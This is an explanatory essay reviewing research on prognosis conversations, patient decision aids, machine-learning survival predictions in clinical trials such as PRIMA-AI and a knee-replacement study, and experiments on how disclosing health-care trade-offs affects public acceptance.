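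Most results so far concern whether hospitals can use the method. The kidney-disease review reports an encouraging pilot among older adults deciding about dialysis. Brasel, Phelan and Schwarze adapted the method for badly injured older people in intensive care, with advice from 48 clinicians, and piloted it at two hospitals (*Best Case/Worst Case for the Trauma ICU*). Fritz, Hernandez and colleagues then introduced it at eight trauma centres, where it reached more than 1,300 patients (*Best Case/Worst Case Communication Tool for Trauma Intensive Care Units*, 2025). Staff used it as intended and thought it helped families, but at some centres they had practical difficulties or met resistance from colleagues.

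Randomised trials are a better test of whether families understood more, because clinicians' impressions can't establish it. *A Communication Tool to Assist Older Adults Facing Dialysis Choices* records a completed kidney failure trial with 407 participants. UC Davis' *A Randomized Clinical Trial of Scenario Planning for Older Adults* describes a larger trial in intensive care, with about 4,500 patients. That trial surveys 1,500 family members and tests whether scenario planning improves communication, eases clinicians' moral distress and changes how long patients stay.

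### Distress, hope and the cost of silence

Doctors who avoid the subject usually say they fear causing distress or taking away hope. Etkind and colleagues found mixed evidence on distress. Some studies suggest that patients without clear information are more anxious than those who have it. But if anxious patients are less likely to ask, their anxiety may be why they lack information, not a result of lacking it.

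The evidence on hope is more reassuring. Etkind and colleagues found little sign that hearing how uncertain their prognosis is reduces hope among patients who want to talk about it, and some patients draw hope from the uncertainty. In *'It's given us the opportunity'*, a British study of serious illness conversations, patients described restoring their hope or finding something else to hope for. One man had lived with cancer for 17 years when his consultant told him he had 12 to 18 months to live. He was glad of the chance to work out what he wanted to happen. Talking helped other patients make plans, but they were still frightened afterwards.

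Avoiding discussion of prognosis also does harm. Patients and families whose doctors avoided it tended to feel unprepared, make no plans and lose trust, and some relatives still regretted the missed conversation after the death. Patients with unrealistic expectations may also go through aggressive treatment they would otherwise have refused. According to Etkind and colleagues, avoidance tended to have these effects unless the patient or family had wanted it.

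This is a good reason to ask every patient what they want to know, but a weak reason to tell every patient their prognosis. A doctor can say more at a later visit but can't take back what the patient has already heard. Waiting for patients to ask is also risky, because a dying patient may die before the next conversation.

It is less clear that more conversations improve understanding. *Communicating about the end of life* argues that patients understand more when conversations start earlier and happen more often. *Prognostic Awareness and Discussions of Incurability* reports that interventions to promote such discussions have failed to improve understanding. Both could be right if doctors who talk more with patients also differ in other ways, or if the interventions produced a single conversation when patients needed several.

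### When the estimate comes from a machine

Staes and colleagues designed a screen to help oncologists discuss a machine-learning prognosis with people who have advanced cancer. The model estimates whether someone about to start a new treatment will survive six months. Thirteen oncologists commented on successive versions in interviews of about an hour. No patients took part, although the oncologists expected to show them the screen.

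The model sorted patients into two groups, depending on whether its output was above or below 30%. An early version of the screen displayed that threshold, and oncologists mistook it for the patient's own chance of surviving. The designers replaced it with how many similar patients had actually survived, with error bars. If cancer specialists can misread the threshold, a patient seeing it at home could easily do the same.

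Choosing words was nearly as hard. "High risk" was confusing on a graph of survival, and one oncologist objected that a chance that a doctor calls "good" may not seem good to a patient. The final version calls the chance of surviving six months "likely" or "low". It shows "low" in green because the designers didn't want to alarm anyone with red.

The oncologists were mostly positive, but they insisted that someone explain the screen to the patient. One complained that it didn't show the patient's chances without treatment.

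Some also saw it as a way to persuade patients. One thought it would be particularly useful with patients who wanted to "push on" when he or she felt hospice care would serve them better. *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma* cites a study of recorded consultations in which doctors most often brought up death to overcome a patient's resistance to their recommendation. A machine's estimate could make that pressure harder to resist, because it looks like a neutral fact. Patients who hear a prognosis only when they disagree with their doctor haven't chosen when to hear it.

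### How a prediction can make itself come true

Another oncologist said that a favourable prediction would give "more confidence" to treat aggressively. A poor one would presumably give less, so if the treatment works, the prediction affects who survives.

Suppose that 100 patients have the same severe pneumonia, and that 40 would die with full treatment and 90 with comfort care alone. A faulty model gives each patient a 70% risk of death, and because of that figure, doctors or families decide against full treatment for 60 of them.

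| | Everyone has full treatment | People act on the 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths with full treatment | 40 of 100 | 16 of 40 |
| Deaths with comfort care | none had it | 54 of 60 |
| All deaths | 40 | 70 |
| Deaths the model predicted | 70 | 70 |

The prediction has led to 30 extra deaths and made the model look perfectly calibrated. A hospital that checked would find that the model predicted 70 deaths and 70 patients died. If nobody had acted on the prediction, the same check would have shown that the model predicted too many deaths.

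The problem is worse if the model gives another 100 patients a 40% risk when they are just as ill as the first 100. They all receive full treatment, and 40 die. The records now make it look as if the model separates high-risk patients from low-risk ones, when the two groups differ only in how doctors treated them. Anyone who trains a new model on those records will build the same mistake into it.

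An accurate warning can also make a model appear to overestimate the risk of death. If doctors respond with extra treatment that saves lives, fewer people die than the model predicted. Some of the trainee family doctors interviewed by Postill and colleagues worried that nobody could properly check a survival estimate that might itself change how long the patient lived.

Fewer treatments and earlier deaths aren't always a sign that something has gone wrong. A patient who knows that her risk of dying is 40% with full treatment and 90% without it may still choose comfort care, and her death wouldn't show that she chose wrongly. The patients in the example never had that choice, because they, or the people deciding for them, were told 70%. That figure is a fair summary of what happens in that hospital, but it is badly wrong as an estimate of what would happen if doctors treated them. An honest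 doctor could give them the figure at the right time and in the right words and still mislead them.

Even if a patient uses her right not to know her prognosis, the estimate can influence how hard her doctors try to save her.

A hospital can catch the error by running the model for a while without showing anyone the results. In the example, it would see 40 deaths where the model predicted 70. Once the model is in use, staff can record when they limited treatment and whether the prediction was part of the reason. They should also be cautious about treating a series of correct predictions as proof that the model is accurate.

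Few developers seem to report doing any of this. *The PALLI-AI Framework* (Mora-Delgado, Rivas Jiménez and Lojo-Cruz, 2026) proposes a 22-item checklist for AI in palliative care, meant to catch self-fulfilling prognoses among other failures. The paper applies the checklist to four published studies, none of which reported a safeguard against this failure. Only one of the four was about a prognostic model, and a team may have safeguards that it didn't write up. But a doctor who wants to tell a patient her estimated risk of dying needs to know whether earlier patients died of the disease or because someone believed a prediction that they would die.

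## What decision aids change, and what adding AI predictions has changed

Decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that set out a medical choice and help people make it. In randomised trials, they have made patients better informed and probably helped more of them choose what suits them. Predictions from AI models have a weaker record. In one trial, doctors mostly did not open them, and the best results come from a tool that gave patients much more than a prediction.

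### What a decision aid contains

According to *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, a summary from Cochrane, which reviews health evidence, a decision aid states the decision and describes the options, including carrying on as before. It gives each option's benefits and harms and helps people work out which matter most to them.

A man with early prostate cancer might have to choose between surgery, radiotherapy and regular monitoring. A decision aid might tell him how many of 100 men like him die of the cancer within ten years under each option, and how many become incontinent. Unlike a leaflet with only survival figures, it might also ask how much he would mind being incontinent, and how much he would mind living with an untreated cancer. In shared decision-making, he takes his answers to his doctor, who corrects any misunderstandings and explains what is different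 about his case, and they choose together.

Patients can use a decision aid before the appointment or go through it with the doctor. Either way, it supplements their conversation.

### What 209 trials found

Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024) combined 209 randomised trials involving 107,698 participants in their Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*. The trials compared decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information, a risk assessment or nothing.

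| Outcome | Decision aid compared with usual care | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 12 points higher out of 100 | 107 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as many people | 25 | High |
| Choice that matches informed values | 1.75 times as many people | 21 | Moderate |
| Decisional conflict: feeling uninformed | 10 points lower | 58 | High |
| Decisional conflict: unsure what matters most | 8 points lower | 55 | High |
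| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as many people | 21 | High |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference | 22 | High |

The number of people a decision aid helps depends on how many would have made a choice that matched their values without it. If 40 of 100 people would do so with usual care, a ratio of 1.75 means that 70 would with the aid. If 20 would with usual care, the aid raises the number to 35.

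The gain in knowledge is the best-supported result and the least surprising. Some people in the comparison groups received no information about their decision, so part of the 12-point gain may come from receiving any information at all.

How well people's choices match their values is the best measure of whether informing them improves those choices, because a patient who knows more but still picks the same unsuitable treatment has gained little. Only 21 of the trials had usable results on this measure, so Cochrane is only moderately confident that decision aids help people choose in line with their values.

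Distress is harder to assess because the review's summary gives a pooled figure for regret but not for distress. *The Meaning of Screening*, a paper about prenatal tests, reports that the review found no evidence that decision aids increase anxiety. In *An online decision aid for patients with prostate cancer*, German men were less distressed and conflicted after using the aid than before, but there was no control group, and they might have become calmer anyway as they got used to the diagnosis. The same paper cites a randomised trial among newly diagnosed men that provides stronger evidence on conflict. Average conflict scores fell from 53 to 31 out of 100 in the group with a decision aid and rose from 49 to 52 in the group without one.

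Decision aids don't seem to take much of the doctor's time. Appointments lasted about a minute and a half longer when doctor and patient used the aid together. When patients used it beforehand, appointment length showed no clear difference, though only 420 people took part in those trials.

Many of these decisions were less directly about life and death than a last round of chemotherapy is. Cancer screening accounted for 44 of the trials, treatments for heart and circulatory disease for 22, mental health treatment for 10 and joint replacement for 9. Another 26 were about treating breast or prostate cancer, which many patients survive for years. Someone deciding whether to be screened usually feels well and can take a month to think, whereas a patient with weeks to live may be exhausted or confused, and may die before she can report regretting a bad choice. The high certainty ratings apply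 to decision aids across all 71 kinds of decision in the review, so they don't show whether the aids would have the same effects at the end of life.

A decision aid also can't help a patient ranked too low by an allocation formula to get an organ, because she has no choice to make.

### A kidney-transplant trial in which the prediction stayed with the doctor

Decision aids have traditionally given figures for broad groups of patients. An AI model could supply an estimate for people much more like the reader, but hospitals often give that estimate to the doctor, who decides whether to mention it.

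*Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* (Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) reports on PRIMA-AI, a trial of this arrangement. More than half of people with a transplanted kidney eventually lose it, and the rest die with it still working. A patient whose transplant is failing may go on dialysis, seek another transplant or choose palliative care. The researchers tested whether a prediction of graft loss (transplant failure) would lead doctors to discuss these options more often.

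Researchers recruited 76 patients at the Charité hospital in Berlin whose transplants were working poorly. They randomly assigned 40 to usual care and 36 to usual care plus the prediction. From the third month, the electronic records of those 36 had a tab showing the patient's estimated risk of losing the transplant within a year. The tab also showed how the risk had changed over time, whether it was low, medium or high, and five factors behind it. Doctors could show this to patients if they chose. In training, they were advised to consider telling patients about a high risk and discussing what the patients would want to do.

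After a year, 14 of the 36 patients with the prediction (39%) remembered talking with their transplant doctor about treatment after graft loss, as did 16 of the 40 without it (40%).

The researchers also found no differences between the groups in how large a part patients wanted or had in decisions, how well they thought doctors involved them, or how they rated the relationship. Median distress was 6 out of 10 at the start and stayed high in both groups. Three patients with the prediction lost their transplants, compared with seven without it, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Two patients in each group needed emergency dialysis in hospital, which earlier planning might have prevented.

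The model itself predicted transplant loss well. When one patient lost the transplant within the year and another kept it, the model gave the first a higher risk about 92% of the time, although this figure is based on few losses.

Patients learned only what their doctors chose to pass on, and most doctors seldom looked at the prediction. In a survey afterwards, one doctor reported using it at every visit, while the others reported using it at 30% of visits or fewer. Some saw no immediate consequence of knowing the risk, and others had no time. They also complained that the prediction was in a separate tab, one click away, and that no alert appeared when the risk was high. Osmanodja and colleagues don't report how many patients saw the graph, so the unchanged distress scores can't show that telling patients their risk is harmless.

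The trial also doesn't prove that the prediction was useless. The researchers planned for 122 patients and expected only 10–15% of the usual-care group to report a conversation. More did, probably because these patients' kidneys were so weak that doctors were already raising the subject. With 76 patients, the result is compatible with the prediction changing the share who have a conversation from 40% to anywhere between about 18% and 64%. Almost a third of the patients also left the study early, and the main result relied on what patients remembered.

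Before the trial began, 92% of the patients who answered wanted to make the final treatment choice themselves or share it with their doctor. In *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems*, a 57-year-old man imagined three contributors to the decision: "the technology, the doctor, and myself as the patient". He wanted them to go through the results together. In PRIMA-AI, doctors could go through the results with their patients but were not required to.

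### Better prognoses, same recommendations

Doctors might have acted differently if they had looked at the prediction every time. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*. They showed 51 American cancer specialists descriptions of three invented patients with advanced lung cancer. The specialists estimated how many months each patient would live and said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care and discuss advance care planning, which means working out what care a patient would want if she became too ill to decide.

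The specialists then read the same description with one more sentence, supposedly from a machine-learning model, and answered again. The sentence gave the patient's life expectancy as a range of months, a comparison with the doctor's other patients, or both. For example, a doctor might read that a woman's life expectancy was 18 to 24 months, or that a man's prognosis was poor compared with the doctor's other patients.

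| What the specialists read | Estimates that counted as accurate |
|---|---|
| The description alone | 55% |
| Description and comparison with other patients | 57% |
| Description and range of months | 82% |
| Description, range and comparison | 88% |

Across all versions of the extra sentence, accuracy rose to 76%. The comparison alone had almost no effect, probably because a doctor who reads that a patient is worse off than most still has to guess what that means in months.

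These gains don't show that a real model would make doctors more accurate. The model was imaginary, and the researchers centred its range on the answer they had already decided was correct. For the woman predicted to live 18 to 24 months, that answer was 21, and any estimate within a third of it counted as accurate, so a doctor could meet that standard by copying a number from the screen. The experiment does show that doctors mostly accept a prediction given in months.

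After seeing the prediction, the specialists changed their recommendations in about two of 153 decisions about advance care planning and about one of 153 about palliative care.

Predictions could change little for the patient with the worst prognosis, because before seeing any, 98% of the specialists would already have discussed care planning and 94% would have referred him to palliative care. For the patient with the best prognosis, the figures were 65% and 43%, although guidelines recommend both for everyone with cancer this advanced. But a doctor who thinks palliative care can wait until a patient is close to death won't refer her sooner after reading a prediction that she will live another three years.

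Parikh and colleagues suggest that the specialists may also have stuck to answers they had given moments earlier, or worried that they lacked the time and staff to do more. They think explaining the prediction might help, but the experiment didn't test this. It also didn't include patients, who might have used an estimate in months differently.

### When patients see the prediction

The most encouraging trials come from a Texas clinic, where patients were considering knee replacement for severe arthritis. The first, *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues, 2021), randomly assigned 129 patients to an AI-based decision aid or to educational material alone. Patients with the full aid made better decisions by the trial's measure, felt more involved, were more satisfied and had better use of their knees.

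In *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with 201 patients and followed them for longer. Both groups received information about arthritis and its treatments. Patients with the full aid also answered questions about how much pain relief they wanted, whether they could take time off to recover and how much surgical risk they would accept. A model trained on more than 700,000 knee replacements then estimated their chances of a worthwhile improvement and of serious complications, including death within 30 days. The patient and surgeon always reviewed the resulting report before the consultation.

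| Result | Full AI decision aid | Education only |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the decision process, out of 100 | 84 | 71 |
| Received the treatment they preferred | 91% | 76% |
| Regret after 6–9 months (lower is better) | 18 | 27 |
| Knee health after 6–9 months, out of 100 | 70 | 47 |
| Had a knee replacement | 25% | 15% |

Decisional conflict was also lower with the full aid. The differences in knee replacements, satisfaction, a separate measure of shared decision-making, and knee health after three months could be due to chance. The last three had improved in the first trial, but the result that held up in both trials was the better decision process.

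It is unclear how much of this was due to the prediction. The control group received neither the prediction nor the questions about preferences, and the questions might account for most of the effect. A trial that gave everyone the questions but only half of them the prediction would show how much the prediction adds.

The surgeons also knew which patients had the full aid. One of the two surgeons had helped develop it, and their university has a royalty agreement with the company behind it. Patients judged the decision process partly by how thoroughly their surgeon discussed the options and asked what they wanted. A surgeon enthusiastic about the full aid might have been more thorough with the patients who had it, regardless of what it predicted.

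The difference in knee health is too large for better choices about surgery to explain. About ten more patients in every 100 had a knee replacement in the group with the full aid. If those extra operations accounted for the whole gap, each would have had to raise a patient's score by more than 200 points on a 100-point scale. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that the aid made patients more engaged and more likely to stick to their treatment, but they didn't test this.

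Similar tools have had mixed results. One trial gave patients an online decision aid and their surgeons a report on the likely results of a knee replacement. The combination improved decisions, mainly by increasing knowledge. When the same researchers tested it again, they found no clear improvement in regret, satisfaction or quality of life, perhaps because patients and surgeons in busy clinics had too little time to use it.

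The Texas model also estimates only what happens after surgery, so patients can't compare their chances with and without a new knee.

Nobody seems to know how often patients see predictions like these. *AI and shared decision-making* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 studies but doesn't give a figure. Thirty of the studies were conceptual papers, and only six were experiments. The review excluded 70 papers on predicting risks or other scores because they mentioned shared decision-making but paid too little attention to how the AI would affect it. Developers usually don't design their systems for shared decisions, so many predictions are probably seen by doctors but not patients. Few models for use near the end of life have reached clinics. Only two of the 57 studies in *Mapping study on AI-based technologies in palliative care* used one prospectively with patients.

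Patients generally seem willing to look at AI predictions. In *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence–Supported Shared Decision-Making in UK Primary Care*, by Spurway, Flanagan and colleagues, 18 people with several long-term illnesses examined a prototype that predicted how different antidepressants would affect an invented patient. They liked having her health information in one place but wanted plain explanations and a doctor to guide them. They had received the material in advance, and the interviewer explained whatever they found difficult. They might have got less out of the tool in a real appointment, since they complained that appointments with their own doctors were too short.

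### Why a good number may change nothing

Suppose a woman would accept an operation if her risk of dying from it were below 20%. Her surgeon guesses 8%, and a better model gives 14%. This corrects a serious mistake, but she still has the operation. If the model had given 25%, she would have refused. A more accurate estimate changes a person's choice only when it crosses their threshold, so it is most likely to matter for people whose original estimate was close to their threshold.

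An estimate also changes little if nobody can act on the risk. Osmanodja and colleagues point out that current treatments can do little about graft loss in the short term. The prediction could still have prompted doctors to prepare patients for dialysis, but the training suggested a conversation and didn't tie a high risk to a specific next step, such as referral to a surgeon.

Even a useful estimate helps only if the doctor opens it, believes it and mentions it, and the patient understands it and has a choice that depends on it. In PRIMA-AI, doctors may have opened the prediction too rarely for the trial to detect a real benefit. Without the prediction, 60 of 100 patients report no conversation about graft loss. Suppose half of them would have one if their doctor opened the prediction. On average, the doctors reported using it at 29% of visits. If that means they opened it for 29% of patients,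 it would reach about 17 of those 60 and produce about 9 extra conversations. The share of patients having one would rise from 40% to 49%, and a trial of 76 people would probably miss that increase.

A patient who understands the estimate may still not do what it seems to recommend. Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, note that older risk calculators have had mixed effects on whether patients follow treatment advice. Not following the advice is a failure only if the advice suited the patient.

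Prompting doctors to act on a prediction can change the care they give. In a large American trial by Manz and colleagues, cancer specialists received weekly lists of patients with a high predicted risk of death, emails comparing how often they and their colleagues held serious illness conversations, and text messages before they saw high-risk patients. According to *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, recorded conversations rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. Patients also received less cancer drug treatment in their last two weeks, but they spent no more time in hospice care and no less in intensive care. Because the trial tested the prompts and predictions together, it can't show how well the prompts would have worked with a simpler way of choosing patients. The prompts went to doctors, and a patient could have had the conversation without learning that an algorithm had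 selected her for it.

Osmanodja and colleagues suggest also sending the patient a letter before the appointment, saying that her kidney function calls for a conversation about future treatment. The letter wouldn't need to include her risk, so she could still decide how much to hear. It would probably worry her, but the conversation would no longer depend on her doctor opening the right tab.

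## How publishing a life-and-death trade-off affects its acceptance

A patient can tell her doctor how much she wants to hear about her prognosis, but a health service that decides who goes without treatment has to choose what to publish for everyone. Political scientists and psychologists have tested how people react to such disclosures, first for decisions made by people rather than algorithms. Explaining a decision afterwards often makes people more willing to accept it, but showing them more of how officials reached it can make them less willing when lives are at stake.

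### Two predictions about openness

*Open Procedures and public legitimacy* (De Fine Licht and Naurin, 2010) explains why openness might raise acceptance and why it might lower it. It might raise acceptance because people who can see officials at work have less reason to suspect them. Hearing the arguments may also persuade people, or at least make them respect the other side. And people tend to accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they think the procedure was fair, which they can judge only if they know what the procedure was.

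The pessimistic prediction is that people will dislike a trade-off once they see it. When someone proposed putting cameras in British operating rooms, surgeons feared that patients would lose faith in them if they learned that surgeons operate to loud rock music. The music may help a surgeon concentrate for eight hours, but it looks careless to an outsider. Similarly, people may agree in general that a health service has to set priorities and still be upset to learn which patients lost out and why.

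Openness can also remind people how little influence they have. De Fine Licht and Naurin cite research in which people who had no say in a decision reacted worse when someone pointed this out. A patient who learns how a committee ranked her, but can't do anything about it, may be angrier than one who doesn't know.

The effect of publishing a trade-off depends heavily on what the institution discloses. Transparency of rationale means publishing only the reasons for a decision. Transparency of process means showing the discussions and negotiations, which gives officials an incentive to hold the real discussion elsewhere. After television cameras arrived at meetings of European Union ministers, a commissioner joked that "we are gaining weight" because the private lunches beforehand had become so long.

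### What happened when people learned more

Jenny de Fine Licht, a political scientist at the University of Gothenburg, ran one of the first experiments on health care and published it in 2011 as *Do We Really Want to Know?* Members of the public read a newspaper article about a health authority that stopped paying for IVF so that it could expand psychiatric care for adolescents. In some versions doctors had made the decision, and in others politicians had, with or without consulting a panel of citizens. Some versions presented the decision favourably and others unfavourably. A control group read only what the authority had decided.

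Afterwards, the control group trusted health care institutions most. The difference was statistically significant even when compared with people who had read a favourable account of a decision in which citizens took part.

In De Fine Licht and Naurin's experiment, even the control group knew that the authority had taken money from one group of patients to treat another, though not who had decided or how. The experiment therefore can't show that people trust a health service more when it hides its trade-offs, although De Fine Licht and Naurin suggest that participants preferred not to know about this kind of choice. Perhaps a trade-off is more upsetting once readers can picture somebody making it. The result also concerns trust in health care institutions as a whole, which people could lose without rejecting this particular decision.

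*Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (de Fine Licht, 2014) then tested, with 1,032 participants, whether the effect of transparency depends on the subject of the decision. The Business of Government (2014) describes the two cases. In one, about culture and leisure, the authorities closed a library to fund a non-profit organisation. In the other, about traffic safety, they built pedestrian crossings instead of traffic barriers. Some participants learned nothing about how the authorities had decided, some read the reasons given afterwards, and others read about a process that was open throughout. Participants rated how fair the process was and said whether they would accept the decision or protest against it.

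Participants accepted the library closure when the process was fully open, even if they disagreed with it. In the traffic case, full openness made them more willing to protest, while giving only the reasons made them less willing. De Fine Licht concluded that giving reasons could bring the benefits of transparency without the possible drawbacks.

This is only indirect evidence about rationing treatment, because both traffic measures were meant to keep people safe and nobody in the story could identify a particular person who would die without a barrier. According to The Business of Government, de Fine Licht still considers either kind of transparency better than none.

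In 2014 she also published experiments on school decisions with Daniel Naurin, Peter Esaiasson and Mikael Gilljam. De Fine Licht and Naurin describe an early version, in which upper secondary students read about a meeting of student and teacher representatives and the principal. The meeting decided on rules for mobile phones in class and on students' right to make formal complaints about teachers. Participants then rated how fair the procedure had been. There were five versions:

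- The meeting took place behind closed doors, and students heard only the decisions.
- The meeting took place behind closed doors, and the representatives explained their reasons afterwards.
- Students could watch by webcam, and also heard the reasons.
- Students could watch and heard the reasons, and participants read an extract in which the representatives discussed the issues respectfully and were willing to change their minds.
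- Students could watch and heard the reasons, and participants read an extract in which the representatives made threats and bargained.

Participants thought the closed meeting without reasons was the least fair. They rated the respectful discussion as fairer than either closed meeting or a webcam with no extract. But a webcam with no extract, or one that showed bargaining, was rated no fairer than giving reasons afterwards. According to the abstract on The Living Library, decision makers can gain legitimacy "simply by justifying carefully afterward" what they decided in private.

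Whether a process seems open may affect acceptance more than whether it is open. In de Fine Licht's *Transparency actually*, an experiment with 1,099 participants, people who thought a process was transparent also thought it fairer and were more willing to accept the result. But their impression depended largely on cues, such as an outsider's statement that the process was transparent. The actual amount of transparency had no direct effect on acceptance. Publishing more may therefore not win acceptance, and an institution might gain it just by calling itself transparent.

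### Why weighing a life against money offends people

A taboo trade-off exchanges something people hold sacred for something ordinary, and people find the comparison itself offensive. *Taboo Trade-offs*, by Fiske and Tetlock, gives the example of asking parents how much money their children are worth. Parents think the question is wrong to ask, not just hard to answer. In Fiske and Tetlock's theory, the offence comes from making the exchange explicit, so a health service may have to make trade-offs that the public would condemn if the service stated them.

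*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) tested how people judge someone who makes such a comparison. Participants read about Robert, a hospital administrator, and Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant. In one version, Robert could spend a million dollars to save Johnny or use it for other things the hospital needed, such as better equipment and higher salaries for doctors. In another, there was only one liver, and Robert had to choose between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old boy. The story also varied in what Robert chose and whether he decided quickly and easily or found the decision hard and thought about it for a long time.

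When the choice was between Johnny and the money, participants condemned Robert more if he took a long time to decide, even if he saved Johnny. They thought he shouldn't have needed to think about it. When the choice was between two boys, which psychologists call a tragic trade-off, taking a long time made him look better because it showed that he took both lives seriously.

Reading about the taboo trade-off also made participants more eager to help with an organ donation campaign. Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing, in which people do something good to feel decent again after thinking about something they consider shameful.

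The two kinds of trade-off are hard to separate in a real hospital. A million dollars could pay to treat other patients, some of whom would otherwise die. The choice would then be tragic, but Robert's story describes it as Johnny's life against equipment and salaries. A hospital that refuses an expensive treatment would probably do better to describe, in general terms, the patients whose care the money pays for than to say that the treatment costs too much. This is honest only if the money does go to those patients.

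Allocating donor livers is closer to a tragic trade-off, because a liver that goes to one patient can't go to another. The weights in the Swedish heart-failure prototype are closer to a taboo one, because they combine quality of life with savings for the health service.

People may also object to a disclosure because the choice is confusing or hard, rather than because it violates a taboo. Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007), in *What's bad is easy*, used 22 scenarios to tell these reactions apart. A clearer explanation might help someone who is confused, but probably not someone who thinks the comparison should never have been made.

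### Measuring the aversion in health policy

In *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this dislike in euros. They analysed the choices of 708 Dutch adults, who each chose between two health insurance policies 14 times. The policies differed in how they changed the monthly premium and in how many patients died because insurance didn't cover the care they needed.

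Economists usually analyse such choices by giving each option a score that falls with every extra death and every extra euro. Smeele and colleagues added a fixed penalty for accepting more deaths in return for a lower premium. For the average participant:

score = −0.0268 × (thousands of extra deaths) − 0.0467 × (extra euros a month) − 0.9458 (only if the option trades lives for a lower premium)

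They illustrate the idea with two imaginary policies, and their estimates give these scores:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in monthly premium | €5 lower | €15 higher |
| Change in patient deaths | 5,000 more | 10,000 fewer |
| Score before the penalty | +0.10 | −0.43 |
| Penalty | −0.95 | None |
| Final score | −0.85 | −0.43 |

Without the penalty, the average participant would choose policy A, although 15,000 more patients die under it than under policy B. With the penalty, the average participant would choose policy B, and the share of people the model predicts would choose it rises from 37% to about 60%. Dividing the penalty by the weight on a euro gives the value of avoiding the trade-off, which is about €20 a month for the average participant. The value was only about €9 when both premiums and deaths rose but the premium rose by less than under the other policy. People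 seem to find it less offensive to spend too little extra on saving lives than to cut spending when more people die as a result.

The penalty greatly changes the price per life that researchers calculate from the answers. A standard model values saving 1,000 lives at €1.98 a month per person, and the model with the penalty values it at €0.57. If 14 million people paid the premium, these would come to about €330,000 and €96,000 per life. An official who published the higher figure as what the public thinks a life is worth would be counting some of the public's dislike of the exchange as part of that worth. The lower figure would be more accurate if the model with the penalty is right, but the public would probably dislike it even more.

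Neither figure is precise enough to settle what a health service should pay. The model for the average participant predicted individual choices only slightly better than a coin toss, partly because people differed so much. When Smeele and colleagues divided participants into three groups, one group would pay about €38 a month to avoid trading lives for a lower premium, and another only about €7. The fixed penalty also assumes that one extra death is as taboo as 5,000, which may not be how people feel.

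In a second experiment, 691 people chose whether to pay higher premiums to improve damaged donor organs, which would save some patients on the waiting list and give others a better quality of life. Some groups were averse to trading these benefits for money, but the average penalty was too small to distinguish from zero.

People may also overstate how much they would pay, because it makes them look generous. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026), in *Do we say what we do?*, ran a similar experiment on organ policy with 651 people and reminded some of them to choose as if the money were real. The reminder lowered the amount people would pay to save lives, but not, on average, the amount they would pay to avoid a taboo trade-off. Religious participants would pay more than others to avoid such a trade-off only when they did not get the reminder.

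All the participants in the Dutch experiments saw the deaths and the premiums, so their choices show how much people dislike making a trade-off themselves. The experiments can't show how much less people would accept a health service's decision if it published the same figures. They do suggest that some people would object to trading deaths against premiums at all, even at a higher price.

### When people are right to object

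People who find out that an institution is doing something wrong should think less of it. De Fine Licht and Naurin argue that when openness exposes corruption, a fall in perceived legitimacy can be a good result. They cite a cross-country comparison in which greater transparency was associated with lower trust in institutions where corruption was relatively common. The same could be true of a prediction model. If publishing the target of the American algorithm that predicted costs had led patients to reject it, that would have been a good result of disclosure.

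This makes a fall in acceptance hard to interpret. An experiment could describe a good policy to some people and a bad one to others, each with or without the details. If the details lowered acceptance only of the bad policy, they would be helping people judge it. The IVF experiment can't show this, because everyone read about the same decision. The school experiment comes closer. Seeing a respectful discussion made the procedure seem fairer than hearing only the reasons did, but seeing threats did not, so participants seem to have responded to how the representatives behaved as well as to how much they could see.

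But the reaction to Robert's hesitation is hard to defend as a response to a bad policy, because Johnny gets his liver whether Robert thinks for a minute or a week. Hesitating would probably reveal bad character in a parent, but an administrator with a fixed budget also has duties to patients who aren't in the story, and he would be neglecting them if he never hesitated. An institution that hides its deliberations to avoid this reaction may keep the public's trust, but it also makes it harder for anyone to notice when it has ignored other patients.

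### Which parts of a disclosure matter

Giving reasons has the best record of increasing acceptance, but it doesn't always help. *A matter of life or death* (Christensen, Himmelroos and Setälä, 2019) tested it on euthanasia, a subject that tends to provoke a gut reaction. The study surveyed 1,243 people in Finland in December 2017, while parliament was considering a citizens' initiative to legalise euthanasia. Participants read about a recommendation for or against legalisation. The accounts varied in who was involved (politicians, experts or ordinary citizens) and in whether they included arguments for the recommendation.

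Perceived legitimacy depended most on whether participants agreed with the result. They also preferred a process that involved experts, and to some extent ordinary citizens, to one that left the decision to politicians. Giving arguments didn't raise perceived legitimacy, and it may have widened the gap between those who got the result they wanted and those who didn't. A patient who has just lost a place in intensive care is more like a Finn with firm views on euthanasia than like someone reading about a pedestrian crossing, so a hospital shouldn't expect a good explanation to console her.

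Reasons can still help people understand a decision they don't accept. Bocconi's *When policy transparency pays* reports an experiment by Maria Cucciniello in which transparency improved people's understanding of a policy but didn't make them more willing to comply when the policy involved sacred values. People need that understanding to challenge a decision, whether or not they ever accept it.

The effect of publishing figures is much less certain. The Swedish experiments varied how much people learned about the process and the reasons, not whether they saw a price per life or a number of expected deaths. A figure could make a taboo trade-off more explicit and therefore more offensive, but it could also reassure people who suspected something worse. To find out, researchers would have to give everyone the same reasons but show the figures to only some people.

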